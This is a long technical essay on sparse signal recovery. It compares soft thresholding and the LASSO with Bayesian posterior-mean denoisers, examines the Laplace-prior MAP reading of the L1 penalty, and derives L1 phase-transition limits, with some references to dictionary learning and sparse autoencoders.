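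At $r = 2$ this proportional shrinkage removes 0.17, half as much as soft thresholding does. It grows with $r$ and exceeds that of soft thresholding above $r = 4.1$. Such inputs are very rare under this prior, since they are about four standard deviations from zero even when the coefficient is nonzero. The shrinkage comes from the Gaussian distribution of the nonzero coefficients. Under a prior with heavier tails, the posterior mean would shrink large inputs less.

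### Bias and leakage

The L1 penalty shrinks every large coefficient by the same amount, however clear the evidence for it. *Accurate Prediction of Phase Transitions in Compressed Sensing* (Donoho, Johnstone and Montanari, 2013) describes this as a frequent criticism of L1 minimization. For a coefficient far above the threshold, the mean squared error is $\tau^2 + \theta^2$, the noise variance plus the squared bias. In the example this is 0.207, compared with 0.090 for returning $r$ unchanged. Sparse autoencoder researchers call this bias "shrinkage".

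A lower threshold reduces the bias but lets more noise through. When the true coefficient is zero, the output is nonzero whenever the noise exceeds the threshold. At $\theta = 1.14\tau$ this happens to 25% of the zero coefficients. With $\theta = \kappa\tau$, the resulting error per zero coefficient is

$$2\tau^2\big[(1+\kappa^2)\,\Phi(-\kappa) - \kappa\,\phi(\kappa)\big],$$

where $\phi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and distribution function of a standard Gaussian. Because 90% of the coefficients are zero, even a small leak on each of them adds up.

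The next table splits each denoiser's mean squared error into the parts due to truly zero and truly nonzero coefficients. It includes a second threshold, 0.405, which is close to the best for this prior.

| Denoiser | Error from zeros | Error from nonzeros | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior mean | 0.0035 | 0.0152 | 0.0187 |
| Soft, $\theta = 0.342$ | 0.0089 | 0.0141 | 0.0230 |
| Soft, $\theta = 0.405$ | 0.0054 | 0.0166 | 0.0220 |

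At the lower threshold, soft thresholding has slightly less error than the posterior mean on the nonzero coefficients. The posterior mean shrinks the small nonzero coefficients almost to zero, but it also suppresses noise on the zeros, which are far more numerous. Raising the threshold to 0.405 lets less noise through on the zeros, but it increases the bias on the nonzero coefficients so much that soft thresholding then has more error than the posterior mean on both groups. No single threshold removes both errors, and even at the best one, the total error is 18% higher than that of the posterior mean.

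At $\theta = 0.342$ the excess error is 0.0043. About 70% of it comes from inputs below 0.91 in absolute value, where soft thresholding mostly returns too much. The rest comes from larger inputs, where it almost always returns too little.

The threshold of 1.14 noise units comes from a worst-case analysis. The signal that is hardest for soft thresholding has infinitely large nonzero coefficients, for which the error in units of $\tau^2$ is

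$$2(1-\rho)\big[(1+\kappa^2)\,\Phi(-\kappa) - \kappa\,\phi(\kappa)\big] + \rho\,(1+\kappa^2).$$

At $\rho = 0.1$ the minimum of this expression is 0.329, at $\kappa = 1.14$. Donoho and colleagues calculated that the smallest worst-case error any scalar denoiser can achieve is 0.3025. When only the signal's density is known, soft thresholding's worst-case error is therefore 9% above the optimum, compared with 23% in the example at the same threshold. This suggests that much of the posterior mean's advantage in the example comes from information about how large the nonzero coefficients tend to be.

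The scalar comparison gives both denoisers the same noise level. In the full problem, a smaller error at one step also reduces the noise at the next, as Schniter points out in *A Simple Derivation of AMP and its State Evolution via First-Order Cancellation* (2019). For example, when $\alpha = 1/2$ and $\Delta = 0.022$, state evolution with soft thresholding at $1.14\tau$ has a fixed point at $\tau^2 = 0.090$. Switching to the posterior mean at that point lowers $\tau^2$ to 0.081 after one step, and further steps lower it more.

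### Why no convex penalty produces the Bayesian curve

One might hope to find a convex penalty whose proximal map is the posterior mean. The steep part of the curve rules this out.

Let $J$ be convex, and let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be the outputs of its proximal map for inputs $r_1 < r_2$. At each minimizer, $r_i - x_i$ is a slope of $J$ at $x_i$. The slopes of a convex function never decrease, so

$$(x_2 - x_1)\big[(r_2 - x_2) - (r_1 - x_1)\big] \ge 0,$$

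which rearranges to $(x_2-x_1)(r_2-r_1) \ge (x_2-x_1)^2$. Hence $|x_2 - x_1| \le |r_2 - r_1|$, and the proximal map never has a slope above one. Gribonval and Nikolova (2018), in *A characterization of proximity operators*, attribute the general result to Moreau. It holds for vectors as well as single numbers, so a convex penalty that couples the coefficients does not help either.

The slope of the posterior mean follows from an identity that Krzakala and colleagues and *Vector Approximate Message Passing* (2016) both use:

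$$\eta_{\text{Bayes}}'(r) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(X \mid r)}{\tau^2}.$$

The slope exceeds one wherever the posterior variance is larger than the noise variance. This can happen when the coefficient could plausibly be either zero or far from zero. In the example, at $r = 0.9$ the coefficient is either zero, with probability 0.34, or near 0.83. The posterior variance is 0.207, which gives a slope of 2.3, close to the maximum. The slope is above one for $|r|$ between about 0.67 and 1.30. If $\rho$ were one, there would be no such uncertainty, and the posterior mean would be a straight line of slope 0.92, which is the proximal map of a ridge penalty.

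A nonconvex penalty can reproduce the posterior mean curve. *On bayesian estimation and proximity operators* (2018) shows that a scalar function is the proximal map of some penalty exactly when it never decreases. The posterior mean meets this condition because its slope is proportional to the posterior variance, which cannot be negative. Donoho and colleagues explain how to construct the penalty $J$ from the denoiser $\eta$. The minimizer $\eta(r)$ satisfies $J'(\eta(r)) = r - \eta(r)$, so each point of the curve gives the slope of $J$ at one output value.

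In the example, this penalty is a steep parabola near zero, concave for outputs between about 0.15 and 1.19, and a shallow parabola beyond that. Unlike $|x|$, it has no corner at zero, so it produces no exact zeros. Its slope reaches 0.52 at an output of 0.15 and falls to 0.11 at 1.19, whereas the L1 penalty has slope 0.342 at every positive output. The nonconvex penalty can therefore shrink small values strongly and large ones only slightly.

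### Selecting the nonzero coefficients

The posterior mean is almost never exactly zero, so by itself it does not select a support (the set of nonzero coefficients). Soft thresholding does, but a threshold chosen for low squared error keeps far too many coefficients. In the example with $\theta = 0.342$, it keeps 74% of the nonzero coefficients and 25% of the zeros. Since zeros are nine times as common, three quarters of the coefficients it keeps are truly zero.

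The Bayesian model provides a separate quantity for this task, the probability $\pi(r)$. Selecting a coefficient when $\pi(r) > 1/2$ minimizes the expected number of mistakes, because it makes the more probable choice for each coefficient. In the example, this rule selects inputs with $|r| > 0.82$. It finds 43% of the nonzero coefficients, and 11% of its selections are false. It misclassifies 6% of all coefficients, compared with 25% for the support of soft thresholding. A higher cut-off on $\pi$ is appropriate when false selections are worse than missed ones. For any cut-off, the average of $1 - \pi$ over the selected coefficients estimates the fraction of selections that are false.

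Soft thresholding with $\theta = 0.82$ would select the same support, but it would also shrink every selected coefficient by 0.82. Its mean squared error would rise to 0.040, more than twice that of the posterior mean. The L1 penalty uses one parameter for both selection and estimation, which need different thresholds, while the posterior provides $\pi$ for selection and the mean for estimation. Bayes-AMP provides both in the full problem. Reeves and Pfister note that its approximate posterior for each coefficient is again Bernoulli-Gaussian.

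Posterior probabilities can also improve variable selection after an ordinary LASSO fit. *Empirical Bayes Variable Selection with Lasso Statistics in the AMP Framework* (Hidmi and Weinstein, 2026) starts from the limit in which each LASSO coefficient behaves like a soft-thresholded noisy copy of the true one. The LASSO coefficients then form a mixture of two groups, one from true zeros and one from true nonzeros. Hidmi and Weinstein rank them by the local false discovery rate, which is the probability that the true coefficient is zero given the LASSO estimate. They don't need to know the prior, because they estimate the density of all nonzero LASSO coefficients by smoothing their histogram and get the density for true zeros from a formula whose parameters they estimate from the fit.

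They proved that, in the large-system limit and under mild conditions, no other ranking based on one LASSO coefficient at a time has a lower proportion of false selections for the same $\lambda$ and the same proportion of true selections. If the second cut-off is used to select the coefficients, the best $\lambda$ is the one that minimizes the mean squared error, so it can be chosen by cross-validation.

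This ranking is the same as ranking by absolute value when the nonzero coefficients are distributed symmetrically around zero, as in the Bernoulli-Gaussian prior used here, but differs when they are not. In one of the paper's illustrations, 8% of the coefficients are centred at 4 and 2% at −3.6, and a LASSO coefficient is selected if it is above 1.41 or below −1.94. In another, with 10,000 coefficients and 20,000 measurements, 10% of the coefficients are nonzero, with mean 3.5. The method selects substantially more of these than the plain or thresholded LASSO does at the same rate of false selections.

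### Refitting after the LASSO

A common remedy for shrinkage is to keep the LASSO's support $S$ and discard its coefficients. One then fits the coefficients in $S$ again by least squares, without a penalty. *Block based refitting in $\ell_{12}$ sparse regularisation* (2019) lists several names for the procedure, among them "OLS post-Lasso", "Hybrid Lasso" and "Debiased Lasso". The LASSO's optimality condition shows what it removes. If $F_S$ contains the selected columns and $v_S$ the signs of the selected coefficients, then

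$$\hat{x}_S = (F_S^{\top}F_S)^{-1}F_S^{\top}y \;-\; \lambda\,(F_S^{\top}F_S)^{-1}v_S.$$

The first term is the least-squares fit and the second is the shrinkage. Refitting removes the shrinkage from every selected coefficient, including false positives.

In the scalar problem, refitting returns $r$ whenever $|r| > \theta$, which is hard thresholding. At $\theta = 0.342$ this raises the mean squared error from 0.0230 to 0.0689, because it restores the full noise on a quarter of the zeros. At $\theta = 0.82$, where few selections are false, it lowers the error from 0.0398 to 0.0235. *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) warns against choosing $\lambda$ by cross-validating the LASSO alone and then refitting with the same value. The alternatives are to cross-validate the whole two-stage procedure or to use a $\lambda$ justified by theory for that procedure.

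Whether refitting helps also depends on the matrix. *Trust, but verify* (2013) finds that refitting can help even when the columns are highly correlated, but can hurt when strong correlation is combined with many nonzero coefficients. The benefit is greater for predicting $Fx$ than for estimating $x$. Since the cases where refitting helps depend on the unknown support, the paper proposes a data-based criterion for choosing between the LASSO and its refitted version.

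Liu (2026), in *Prediction Suboptimality of the Lasso in Sparse Linear Regression*, studies an estimator that refits on the selected columns with a ridge penalty on the distance from the LASSO coefficients. A small penalty gives nearly the full refit, and a large one leaves the LASSO coefficients almost unchanged. Liu's lower bound on the gain in prediction has a positive term from the removed shrinkage and a negative term from the largest correlation between the noise and a selected column. The bound therefore guarantees an improvement when the LASSO penalty $\lambda$ is large enough relative to that correlation, which can happen even at the values of $\lambda$ that standard theory recommends.

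For a large random $F$ and a known prior, one can do better than refitting. If the LASSO solution $\hat{x}$ has $k$ nonzero coefficients, the fixed-point equations of AMP give

$$r = \hat{x} + \frac{F^{\top}(y - F\hat{x})}{\alpha - k/N},$$

which undoes the soft thresholding and recovers the noisy input for every coefficient, selected or not. Applying $\eta_{\text{Bayes}}$ to this $r$ once would lower the error in the example from 0.0230 to 0.0187. Continuing with Bayes-AMP would lower it further, because the noise level $\tau$ in $r$ is still the one that the L1 penalty produced.

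## Whether L1-penalized least squares is a MAP estimate under a Laplace prior

Papers often justify the L1 penalty by assuming that the signal's coefficients follow a Laplace distribution. The algebra behind this interpretation is correct, but it does not show that the L1 penalty suits Laplace signals, or that someone who uses the penalty believes the coefficients are Laplace-distributed.

### The reading and its strongest case

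The Laplace density with rate $b$ is $P(x) = \frac{b}{2}e^{-b|x|}$, and its negative logarithm is $b|x|$ plus a constant. With Gaussian noise of variance $\Delta$, therefore,

$$-\Delta\log P(x \mid y) = \tfrac12\|y-Fx\|^2 + \Delta b\sum_i|x_i| + \text{const}.$$

The vector with the highest posterior density, known as the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate, is thus the LASSO solution with $\lambda = \Delta b$. Tibshirani pointed this out in 1996.

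In 2008, Park and Casella turned this interpretation into a full Bayesian model, the "Bayesian LASSO". As *A Bayesian Lasso based Sparse Learning Model* (2019) explains, they made the Laplace prior conditional on the noise variance and sampled the posterior with a Gibbs sampler, which redraws a few unknowns at a time. With this prior, the joint posterior of the coefficients and noise variance generally has a single mode. The samples give a spread of values for each coefficient, but they do not select variables, because a draw from a continuous posterior is never exactly zero.

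The MAP interpretation fits sparse coding most naturally. In their 1997 paper, Olshausen and Field modeled an image patch as a sum of basis functions, weighted by independent random coefficients, plus noise. Under this model, the sparsity penalty is the negative log of the coefficients' prior, and learning a dictionary means making the observed images more probable.

A common objection is that the mode is not a proper Bayesian estimate. The posterior mean minimizes expected squared error, whereas the mode minimizes an expected cost only in a degenerate limit, where every estimate except an exact hit costs the same. *Maximum-A-Posteriori Estimates in Linear Inverse Problems with Log-concave Priors* (2014) answers this objection with a less artificial cost. For the L1 penalty and a Laplace prior, the cost works out to

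$$C(x,\hat x) = \tfrac12\|F(x-\hat x)\|^2 + 2\lambda\sum_{i:\,x_i\hat x_i<0}|\hat x_i|,$$

which is the prediction error plus a charge for every coefficient estimated with the wrong sign.

One can check this in the scalar problem $r = x + \tau Z$, where the MAP estimate is soft thresholding with $\theta = \tau^2 b$. The posterior mean under the Laplace prior is

$$\mathbb{E}[x\mid r] = r - \theta\,\big[P(x>0\mid r) - P(x<0\mid r)\big].$$

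For a positive estimate $a$, the derivative of the expected cost is $a - \mathbb{E}[x\mid r] + 2\theta P(x<0\mid r)$. Setting this to zero and substituting the posterior mean gives $a = r-\theta$.

The LASSO is therefore a Bayes estimator for Laplace signals, but for a cost that contains $\lambda = \Delta b$ and so depends on the prior. Gribonval and Nikolova object that this makes the task depend on the model of the data. They find it more natural to choose a task and a prior first and derive the penalty from both.

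They see a deeper problem, which is that the mode depends on how one parametrizes the unknown. Suppose one writes each coefficient as $x = u^3$. The density of $u$ then contains a factor $3u^2$, which vanishes at $u=0$, so the most probable $u$ is never zero and the MAP estimate is no longer sparse. Still, the mean is not always the better summary. In phase unwrapping, where the unknown matters only up to multiples of $2\pi$, the posterior has several equivalent peaks, and the mean can fall between them and be useless.

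### Every posterior mean is also a penalized fit

Gribonval showed in 2011 that a penalty does not reveal which prior and which estimator lie behind it. His paper, *Should penalized least squares regression be interpreted as Maximum A Posteriori estimation?*, concerns a vector $r = x + \tau Z$ observed in white Gaussian noise. For any prior that is not confined to a hyperplane, there is a penalty $\varphi$ such that the posterior mean $\psi(r)$ is the only minimizer, and the only stationary point, of

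$$\tfrac12\|r-x\|^2 + \varphi(x).$$

The proof starts from Tweedie's formula, which expresses the posterior mean through the density $p(r)$ of the observation:

$$\psi(r) = r + \tau^2\nabla\log p(r).$$

Differentiating $p(r)$ under the integral over $x$ proves it. As in the scalar case, the derivative of $\psi$, here a Jacobian matrix $J(r)$, is the posterior covariance divided by $\tau^2$. This matrix is positive definite, so $\psi$ never maps two observations to the same estimate. One can therefore define a function on the outputs of $\psi$ by

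$$\varphi(\psi(r)) = -\tfrac12\|r-\psi(r)\|^2 - \tau^2\log p(r),$$

and set it to infinity everywhere else. Differentiating both sides and using Tweedie's formula gives $J\,\nabla\varphi(\psi(r)) = J\,(r-\psi(r))$, hence $\nabla\varphi(\psi(r)) = r-\psi(r)$.

For a fixed observation $r$, the gradient of the penalized objective at a possible output $x = \psi(r')$ is $r'-r$, which is zero only when $r'=r$. The corresponding output, $x = \psi(r)$, is a minimum because the objective increases as $r'$ moves away from $r$ along any straight line $r' = r+tv$. Its rate of change is $t\,v^{\top}J(r')\,v$, which is positive for every $t>0$.

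For a Gaussian prior, $\varphi$ equals $-\tau^2\log P(x)$ up to a constant, and the posterior mean and mode coincide. For any other prior the two functions differ, and $\varphi$ also changes with the noise level, which a prior should not do. After normalization, $e^{-\varphi/\tau^2}$ is a probability density, so the same estimator is the posterior mean under one prior and the posterior mode under another. When the first prior is Bernoulli-Gaussian, the second is smooth and has no point mass at zero, although most of the true coefficients are exactly zero.

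Gribonval and Machart (2013), in *Reconciling “priors” & “priors” without prejudice?*, extended the theorem to $y = Fx+w$ with any full-rank $F$ and correlated Gaussian noise, provided the squared error is weighted to match the noise covariance. They also proved that, for invertible $F$, the penalty is convex exactly when the density of $y$ is log-concave. A log-concave prior is sufficient for this but not necessary. Under the Bernoulli-Gaussian prior with $\rho=0.1$ and $\sigma^2=1$, the scalar penalty becomes convex once $\tau$ exceeds about 1.06, because that much noise makes zero and nonzero coefficients hard to tell apart. The denoiser then no longer has the steep section that rules out a convex penalty at $\tau=0.3$.

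The L1 penalty never yields a posterior mean. Gribonval and Machart derive this for invertible $F$ by showing that the penalty of a posterior mean is smooth, whereas the L1 penalty has corners. For $\alpha<1$ it follows because different data always give different posterior means, but the LASSO returns the zero vector for every $y$ whose correlations with the columns of $F$ are all below $\lambda$. The theorem therefore does not supply another prior under which the LASSO is exactly optimal for squared error, though it does show that one cannot in general infer a prior from a penalty.

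The squared-error term does not identify the noise distribution either. Gribonval and Nikolova proved that, for a scalar with additive noise, the posterior mean under every prior is a penalized least-squares estimate if and only if the noise density is log-concave. Laplace noise meets this condition, although the MAP estimate under it would use an absolute-value misfit instead of a squared one. They proved a similar result for Poisson counts. For vectors with additive noise and unweighted squared error, only white Gaussian noise makes the posterior mean a penalized least-squares estimate for every prior.

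### Laplace samples are not sparse

If L1 owed its success to a Laplace model of the signal, it should work especially well on Laplace data. Gribonval, Cevher and Davies (2011), in *Compressible Distributions for High-dimensional Statistics*, showed that it works badly there. A Laplace coefficient is zero with probability zero, so the question is whether a few large coefficients dominate the vector. For rate one, the largest fraction $\kappa$ of the coefficients are those with $|x| > \ln(1/\kappa)$. Integrating $x^2$ over the remaining ones gives their share of the squared length:

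$$G_2(\kappa) = 1 - \kappa\Big(1 + \ln\tfrac1\kappa + \tfrac12\ln^2\tfrac1\kappa\Big).$$

At $\kappa = 0.1$ this is 0.40, so keeping only the largest tenth of a Laplace vector's coefficients loses 40% of its squared length, while a Bernoulli-Gaussian vector with $\rho=0.1$ loses nothing. Capturing 99% of a Laplace vector's squared length takes about 65% of its coefficients.

Gribonval and colleagues then compared two ways of reconstructing such a vector from noiseless Gaussian measurements. One is plain least squares, which returns the exact fit with the smallest sum of squares and has relative squared error $1-\alpha$. The other is an idealized sparse method, an "oracle" that knows the positions of the $k$ largest coefficients and fits only those. With $\kappa = k/N$, its relative squared error is

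$$\frac{G_2(\kappa)}{1-\kappa/\alpha}.$$

The numerator falls as the oracle fits more coefficients, but the denominator falls too, because the fit becomes less stable. At $\alpha = 0.1$, the best choice of $k$ gives an error of 0.93, compared with 0.90 for least squares. Least squares has a lower error at every $k$ when $\alpha$ is below about 0.15. Above that value, the oracle is better. It still needs many measurements, with $\alpha$ above 0.7 to reach a relative squared error of 10% and above 0.9 to reach 1%.

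At low $\alpha$, least squares beats even an oracle-assisted sparse fit on data drawn from the Laplace prior, which supposedly justifies L1. It does so even though it is the noiseless MAP estimate under a Gaussian prior, which is the wrong prior for these data.

The performance of L1 minimization depends more on a density's heavy tails than on a sharp peak at zero. The same work shows that least squares beats the oracle at low enough $\alpha$ for every continuous density with a finite fourth moment. For densities with infinite variance, the relative error of L1 minimization tends to zero at any fixed $\alpha$ as $N$ grows. This second result is limited because a few very large coefficients then account for nearly all of the squared length, so the small ones barely affect the relative error. Neither theorem covers the Bernoulli-Gaussian prior, whose point mass at zero makes its samples exactly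 sparse.

The distinction also affects how one models images. Gribonval and colleagues fitted distributions to the wavelet coefficients of photographs, using patches from 8-by-8 to 256-by-256 pixels. A generalized Gaussian density matched the histogram at the smallest size, but it described the large coefficients poorly at higher resolutions. Heavy-tailed densities with infinite variance fitted better across sizes. Most coefficients in a histogram are small, so a density can match it well and still misrepresent the tail behaviour on which L1 depends.

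### The posterior around the LASSO solution

*Bayesian linear regression with sparse priors* (Castillo, Schmidt-Hieber and van der Vaart, 2015) showed that the posterior whose mode is the LASSO estimate cannot provide the error bars that the Bayesian LASSO is meant to give. In the paper's example, $F$ is the identity matrix, the noise has variance one, the true vector is zero, and the penalty is of the usual order, $\lambda = \sqrt{2\log N}$. The LASSO estimate achieves close to the best possible rate in this setting, but as $N$ grows, the posterior puts almost no probability within a distance of order $\sqrt{N/\log N}$ of the truth.

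For $N = 10{,}000$, where $\lambda = 4.29$, the expected squared error summed over all coordinates is about 0.015 for the mode, 95 for the posterior mean and just over 1,000 for a random draw from the posterior. Near zero, the posterior of each coefficient is roughly a Laplace density with rate $\lambda$, so a draw has a squared size of about $2/\lambda^2$, which is small for one coefficient but adds up over 10,000. The mode avoids this error because it lies exactly at the corner of the density, which is at zero.

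Castillo and colleagues attribute the failure to the prior's single rate parameter, which would have to be both large enough to shrink the zero coefficients towards zero and moderate enough to allow for the nonzero ones. They conclude that the LASSO performs well because of the geometry of its penalty rather than its link to Bayesian inference. Their theorem covers only the identity matrix, but *Nearly optimal Bayesian Shrinkage for High Dimensional Regression* (2017) also reports that, under regularity conditions, the Bayesian LASSO's posterior in regression is inconsistent in L1 distance.

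The trouble lies in using a single Laplace density for all coefficients, and priors that handle the two demands separately do better. Castillo and colleagues first draw the number of nonzero coefficients from a distribution that strongly favours small numbers, then draw their values from a Laplace density. The full posterior concentrates at the optimal rate, given suitable conditions on $F$. The spike-and-slab LASSO instead mixes a narrow and a wide Laplace density. According to *Spike-and-Slab Meets LASSO* (2020), its mode and full posterior both reach nearly optimal rates in several models.

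The mode and mean also correspond to different temperatures $T=1/u$ in the family $e^{-uC(x)}$ from the replica calculation, with $T=0$ for the LASSO and $T=\Delta$ for the Laplace posterior. Dalalyan, Grappin and Paris (2016), in *On the Exponentially Weighted Aggregate with the Laplace Prior*, studied the mean at temperatures between these two. Their bound on the prediction error $\|F(\hat x - x)\|^2/M$ is the LASSO bound plus $2T/\alpha$ in the notation used here.

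At $T=\Delta$ and $\alpha<1$, this term exceeds $2\Delta$, so the bound is worse than the error $\Delta$ of using the raw data $y$ as the prediction. The mean attains the optimal rate at a temperature of order $\rho\Delta$. But the distribution at $T=\rho\Delta$ is the posterior for a noise variance of $\rho\Delta$ and a Laplace rate of $\lambda/(\rho\Delta)$, so averaging works well only under a model that misdescribes the data. With $\rho=0.1$, this model assumes one tenth of the actual noise variance and coefficients a tenth as large as under the usual reading.

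### Maximizing over codes or integrating them out

When the dictionary is unknown, the choice between a mode and an average also affects which dictionary one learns. The L1 approach maximizes over both unknowns:

$$\min_{D,X}\;\tfrac12\|Y-DX\|^2 + \lambda\sum_{i,\mu}|X_{i\mu}|.$$

In the generative model, by contrast, the likelihood of a dictionary involves an integral over all codes $x$ that could have produced each sample $y_\mu$:

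$$\max_D\;\sum_{\mu=1}^P\log\int P(y_\mu\mid D,x)\,P(x)\,dx.$$

If the columns can be rescaled freely, the dictionary grows without bound in the joint problem but not when $x$ is integrated out. With a single number $d$ as the dictionary and data $y = dx+w$, doubling $d$ and halving every $x$ leaves $dx$ unchanged but halves the penalty, so the joint objective keeps falling as $d$ goes to infinity. After integration over $x$, $y$ has variance $2d^2/b^2+\Delta$, so a very large $d$ would imply data far larger than those observed.

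*Sparse Autoencoders, Again?* (Lu, Zhu et al., 2025) describes the same scaling problem in sparse autoencoders. Researchers avoid it by penalizing the decoder weights, fixing their norm, or allowing only a set number of nonzero codes. These remedies make the joint problem well posed, but its objective still differs from the integral over the codes. The joint objective depends on the height of the posterior peak for each sample, while the integral also depends on the peak's width, so a dictionary can score well on one and badly on the other.

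Integrating over codes can also remove local minima. *Marginalization is not Marginal* (Wipf, 2023) proves this for a simplified problem in which all samples use the same few dictionary columns, and the dictionary is known except for a scale factor on each column, which the model learns. The paper compares an ordinary autoencoder with a variational autoencoder, whose encoder outputs a Gaussian distribution over codes instead of a single code. In the limit of vanishing noise, every local minimum of the variational objective recovers the sparsest exact representation, provided that fewer than $M$ columns are active and their coefficients differ enough in size. For some dictionaries that satisfy the same conditions, the ordinary autoencoder still has bad local minima with any sparsity penalty from a broad class.

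In simulations with coefficients of widely different sizes, the variational version almost always succeeded, up to the limit for any algorithm. The ordinary autoencoder did much worse than it had with coefficients of equal size. The variational version has this advantage only if its encoder represents correlations between coefficients. If the encoder treats them as independent, as in many practical variational autoencoders, its objective in the noiseless limit is the same as that of an ordinary autoencoder with a logarithmic penalty.

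This is indirect evidence about dictionary learning, where the columns' directions are unknown and each sample has its own support. Lu and colleagues point out that the usual variational method for dictionary learning fills unused code dimensions with noise. The decoder can block this noise only by setting those dimensions' weights to zero for all samples, so the method tends to settle on one fixed set of active dimensions.

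### What the reading licenses

Interpreting the L1 penalty as a Laplace prior lets us use tools for posterior modes, and it gives $\lambda=\Delta b$ if the signal is Laplace. Setting $\lambda$ this way for a sparse signal can work very badly, but it sometimes works well. For example, a Bernoulli-Gaussian prior with $\rho=0.1$ and $\sigma^2=1$ has the same variance as a Laplace prior with rate $b=4.47$. In the scalar problem with $\tau=0.3$, this rate gives a threshold $\tau^2b$ of 0.402, which is almost exactly the best one.

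That agreement is a coincidence, because the Laplace threshold is proportional to the noise variance, while at low noise the best threshold for a sparse signal is proportional to the noise standard deviation. At $\tau=0.03$ the Laplace prior gives a threshold of only $0.13\tau$, which leaves 89% of the true zeros with nonzero estimates. Its mean squared error is about 2.5 times that of a threshold of $1.14\tau$. Someone who wants sparse estimates should therefore choose $\lambda$ by its predicted or cross-validated error, and not use the spread of the Laplace posterior as an error bar.

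## Exact recovery without noise and the region lost by L1

Without noise, the L1 estimator and Bayes-AMP either recover the signal exactly or fail, so one can compare them by how many measurements they need. For large random problems, each method has a sharp boundary between success and failure in the plane of ρ and α. At α = 0.5 with Gaussian nonzeros, L1 minimization recovers the signal up to a density ρ of about 0.193 and Bayes-AMP up to about 0.317, while no method can go beyond 0.5. With 10,000 unknowns and 5,000 measurements, these limits are 1,930, 3,170 and 5,000 nonzero coefficients.

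### Deriving the L1 line

Let $R(\tau)$ be a denoiser's mean squared error at noise level $\tau$, divided by $\tau^2$. When $\Delta = 0$, state evolution becomes

$$\tau_{t+1}^2 = \frac{R(\tau_t)}{\alpha}\,\tau_t^2.$$

The noise level shrinks as long as $R(\tau_t) < \alpha$. The error therefore goes to zero if $R$ stays below $\alpha$ at every level from the starting value down. Otherwise the iteration stops at the first level where $R = \alpha$.

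For soft thresholding with threshold $\kappa\tau$, the worst case is a signal with infinitely large nonzero coefficients. As $\tau$ falls, every nonzero coefficient becomes large compared with the noise, so $R$ rises towards its worst-case value. Exact recovery requires $\alpha$ to exceed that value, and the best choice of $\kappa$ gives the L1 line:

$$\alpha_{L1}(\rho) = \min_{\kappa}\Big\{\rho(1+\kappa^2) + 2(1-\rho)\big[(1+\kappa^2)\Phi(-\kappa) - \kappa\phi(\kappa)\big]\Big\}.$$

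Donoho, Maleki and Montanari (2010), in *The Noise-Sensitivity Phase Transition in Compressed Sensing*, used the same worst-case formula and found that this line also marks where the LASSO's worst-case error stops being bounded by a multiple of the noise variance.

Setting the derivative with respect to $\kappa$ to zero gives $\rho\kappa = 2(1-\rho)[\phi(\kappa) - \kappa\Phi(-\kappa)]$. Substituting this into the formula leaves

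$$\alpha = \rho + 2(1-\rho)\Phi(-\kappa).$$

The right-hand side is the fraction of coefficients that pass the threshold when all the true nonzeros are far above it. At the boundary, the estimate therefore has as many nonzero entries as there are measurements. By the earlier relation $\lambda = \theta(\alpha - \langle\eta'\rangle)$, the LASSO penalty is then zero, which is basis pursuit. Krzakala and colleagues derive the same two equations from the replica calculation. For $\alpha = 0.5$, the solution is $\kappa \approx 0.88$ and $\rho \approx 0.193$.

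At $\rho = 0.1$, the minimum of 0.329 consists of 0.100 from noise on the nonzero coefficients, 0.130 from the squared bias caused by shrinking them, and 0.099 from noise that remains on the zero coefficients. Only the first part is unavoidable once the support is known, so the other two account for 70% of the measurements that L1 needs.

### Faces of a polytope

Donoho and Tanner had found the same line earlier through a geometric argument that involves no algorithm. The vectors with $\sum_i|x_i| \le 1$ form a polytope with $2N$ corners, at plus and minus each unit vector. A signal with $k$ nonzero entries, scaled so that their absolute values sum to one, lies inside a face with $k$ corners. The matrix $F$ maps the polytope to $M$ dimensions. If the image of the face is still a face of the image polytope, no other point of the original polytope has the same measurements, and L1 minimization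 recovers the signal. If the image of the face falls into the interior, some vector with a smaller sum of absolute values has the same measurements, and L1 fails.

The toy example with $F = (1\;\;2)$ shows both cases. The polytope is a square with corners $(\pm1, 0)$ and $(0, \pm1)$, and $F$ maps it onto the segment from −2 to 2. The corners $(0,\pm1)$ map to the ends of the segment, while $(\pm1,0)$ map to points inside it. L1 minimization therefore recovers every signal whose only nonzero entry is the second, but no signal whose only nonzero entry is the first.

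There are $2^k\binom{N}{k}$ faces with $k$ corners, one for each choice of support and signs. The fraction that remain faces after the projection is the probability that L1 recovers a signal with random support and signs. For a large random projection, this fraction drops from nearly one to nearly zero at the L1 line. Donoho and colleagues point out in their work on minimax denoising that a problem in combinatorial geometry thus has the same answer as a problem about estimating one number from a noisy observation.

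The geometry also explains why the sizes of the nonzeros don't matter. All signals inside the same face are either recovered or lost together, whatever their coefficients. One can see this without polytopes by moving from the signal $x$, with support $S$, a small distance $\epsilon$ in a direction $h$ with $Fh = 0$. The sum of absolute values changes by

$$\epsilon\Big(\sum_{i\in S}\mathrm{sign}(x_i)\,h_i + \sum_{i\notin S}|h_i|\Big).$$

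Because the objective is convex, $x$ is the unique minimizer if and only if this change is positive for every nonzero $h$ with $Fh=0$. The condition depends on the support and signs of $x$, but not on the magnitudes of its entries. With a Gaussian $F$, the signs don't affect the probability of recovery either, because flipping the sign of a column leaves the distribution of $F$ unchanged.

The number of measurements L1 needs does not depend on the sizes of the nonzeros, so it would not fall even if nine tenths of them were a thousand times larger than the rest.

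### Non-negative signals

Knowing that no coefficient is negative lowers the L1 line. The estimator then minimizes the sum of the coefficients subject to $Fx = y$ and $x \ge 0$, and its denoiser is $\max(r - \theta, 0)$. Large positive coefficients have the same error as before, but noise on a true zero gets through only when it is positive, which halves the leakage:

$$\alpha_{L1}^{+}(\rho) = \min_{\kappa}\Big\{\rho(1+\kappa^2) + (1-\rho)\big[(1+\kappa^2)\Phi(-\kappa) - \kappa\phi(\kappa)\big]\Big\}.$$

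When the signal is known to be non-negative, L1 recovery at $\rho = 0.1$ requires $\alpha = 0.265$ instead of 0.329. At $\alpha = 0.5$, the largest recoverable density rises from 0.193 to 0.279. The optimal threshold at $\rho = 0.1$ also falls from $1.14\tau$ to $0.90\tau$, because less noise passes the threshold at the zero entries and a lower threshold reduces the bias. The non-negative limit is relevant to many sparse autoencoders, whose codes cannot be negative.

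### The counting limit

A signal with $k = \rho N$ nonzeros drawn from a continuous distribution needs at least $k$ measurements. With $M < k$ measurements, even knowing the support would leave $M$ equations in $k$ unknowns, and infinitely many solutions would fit.

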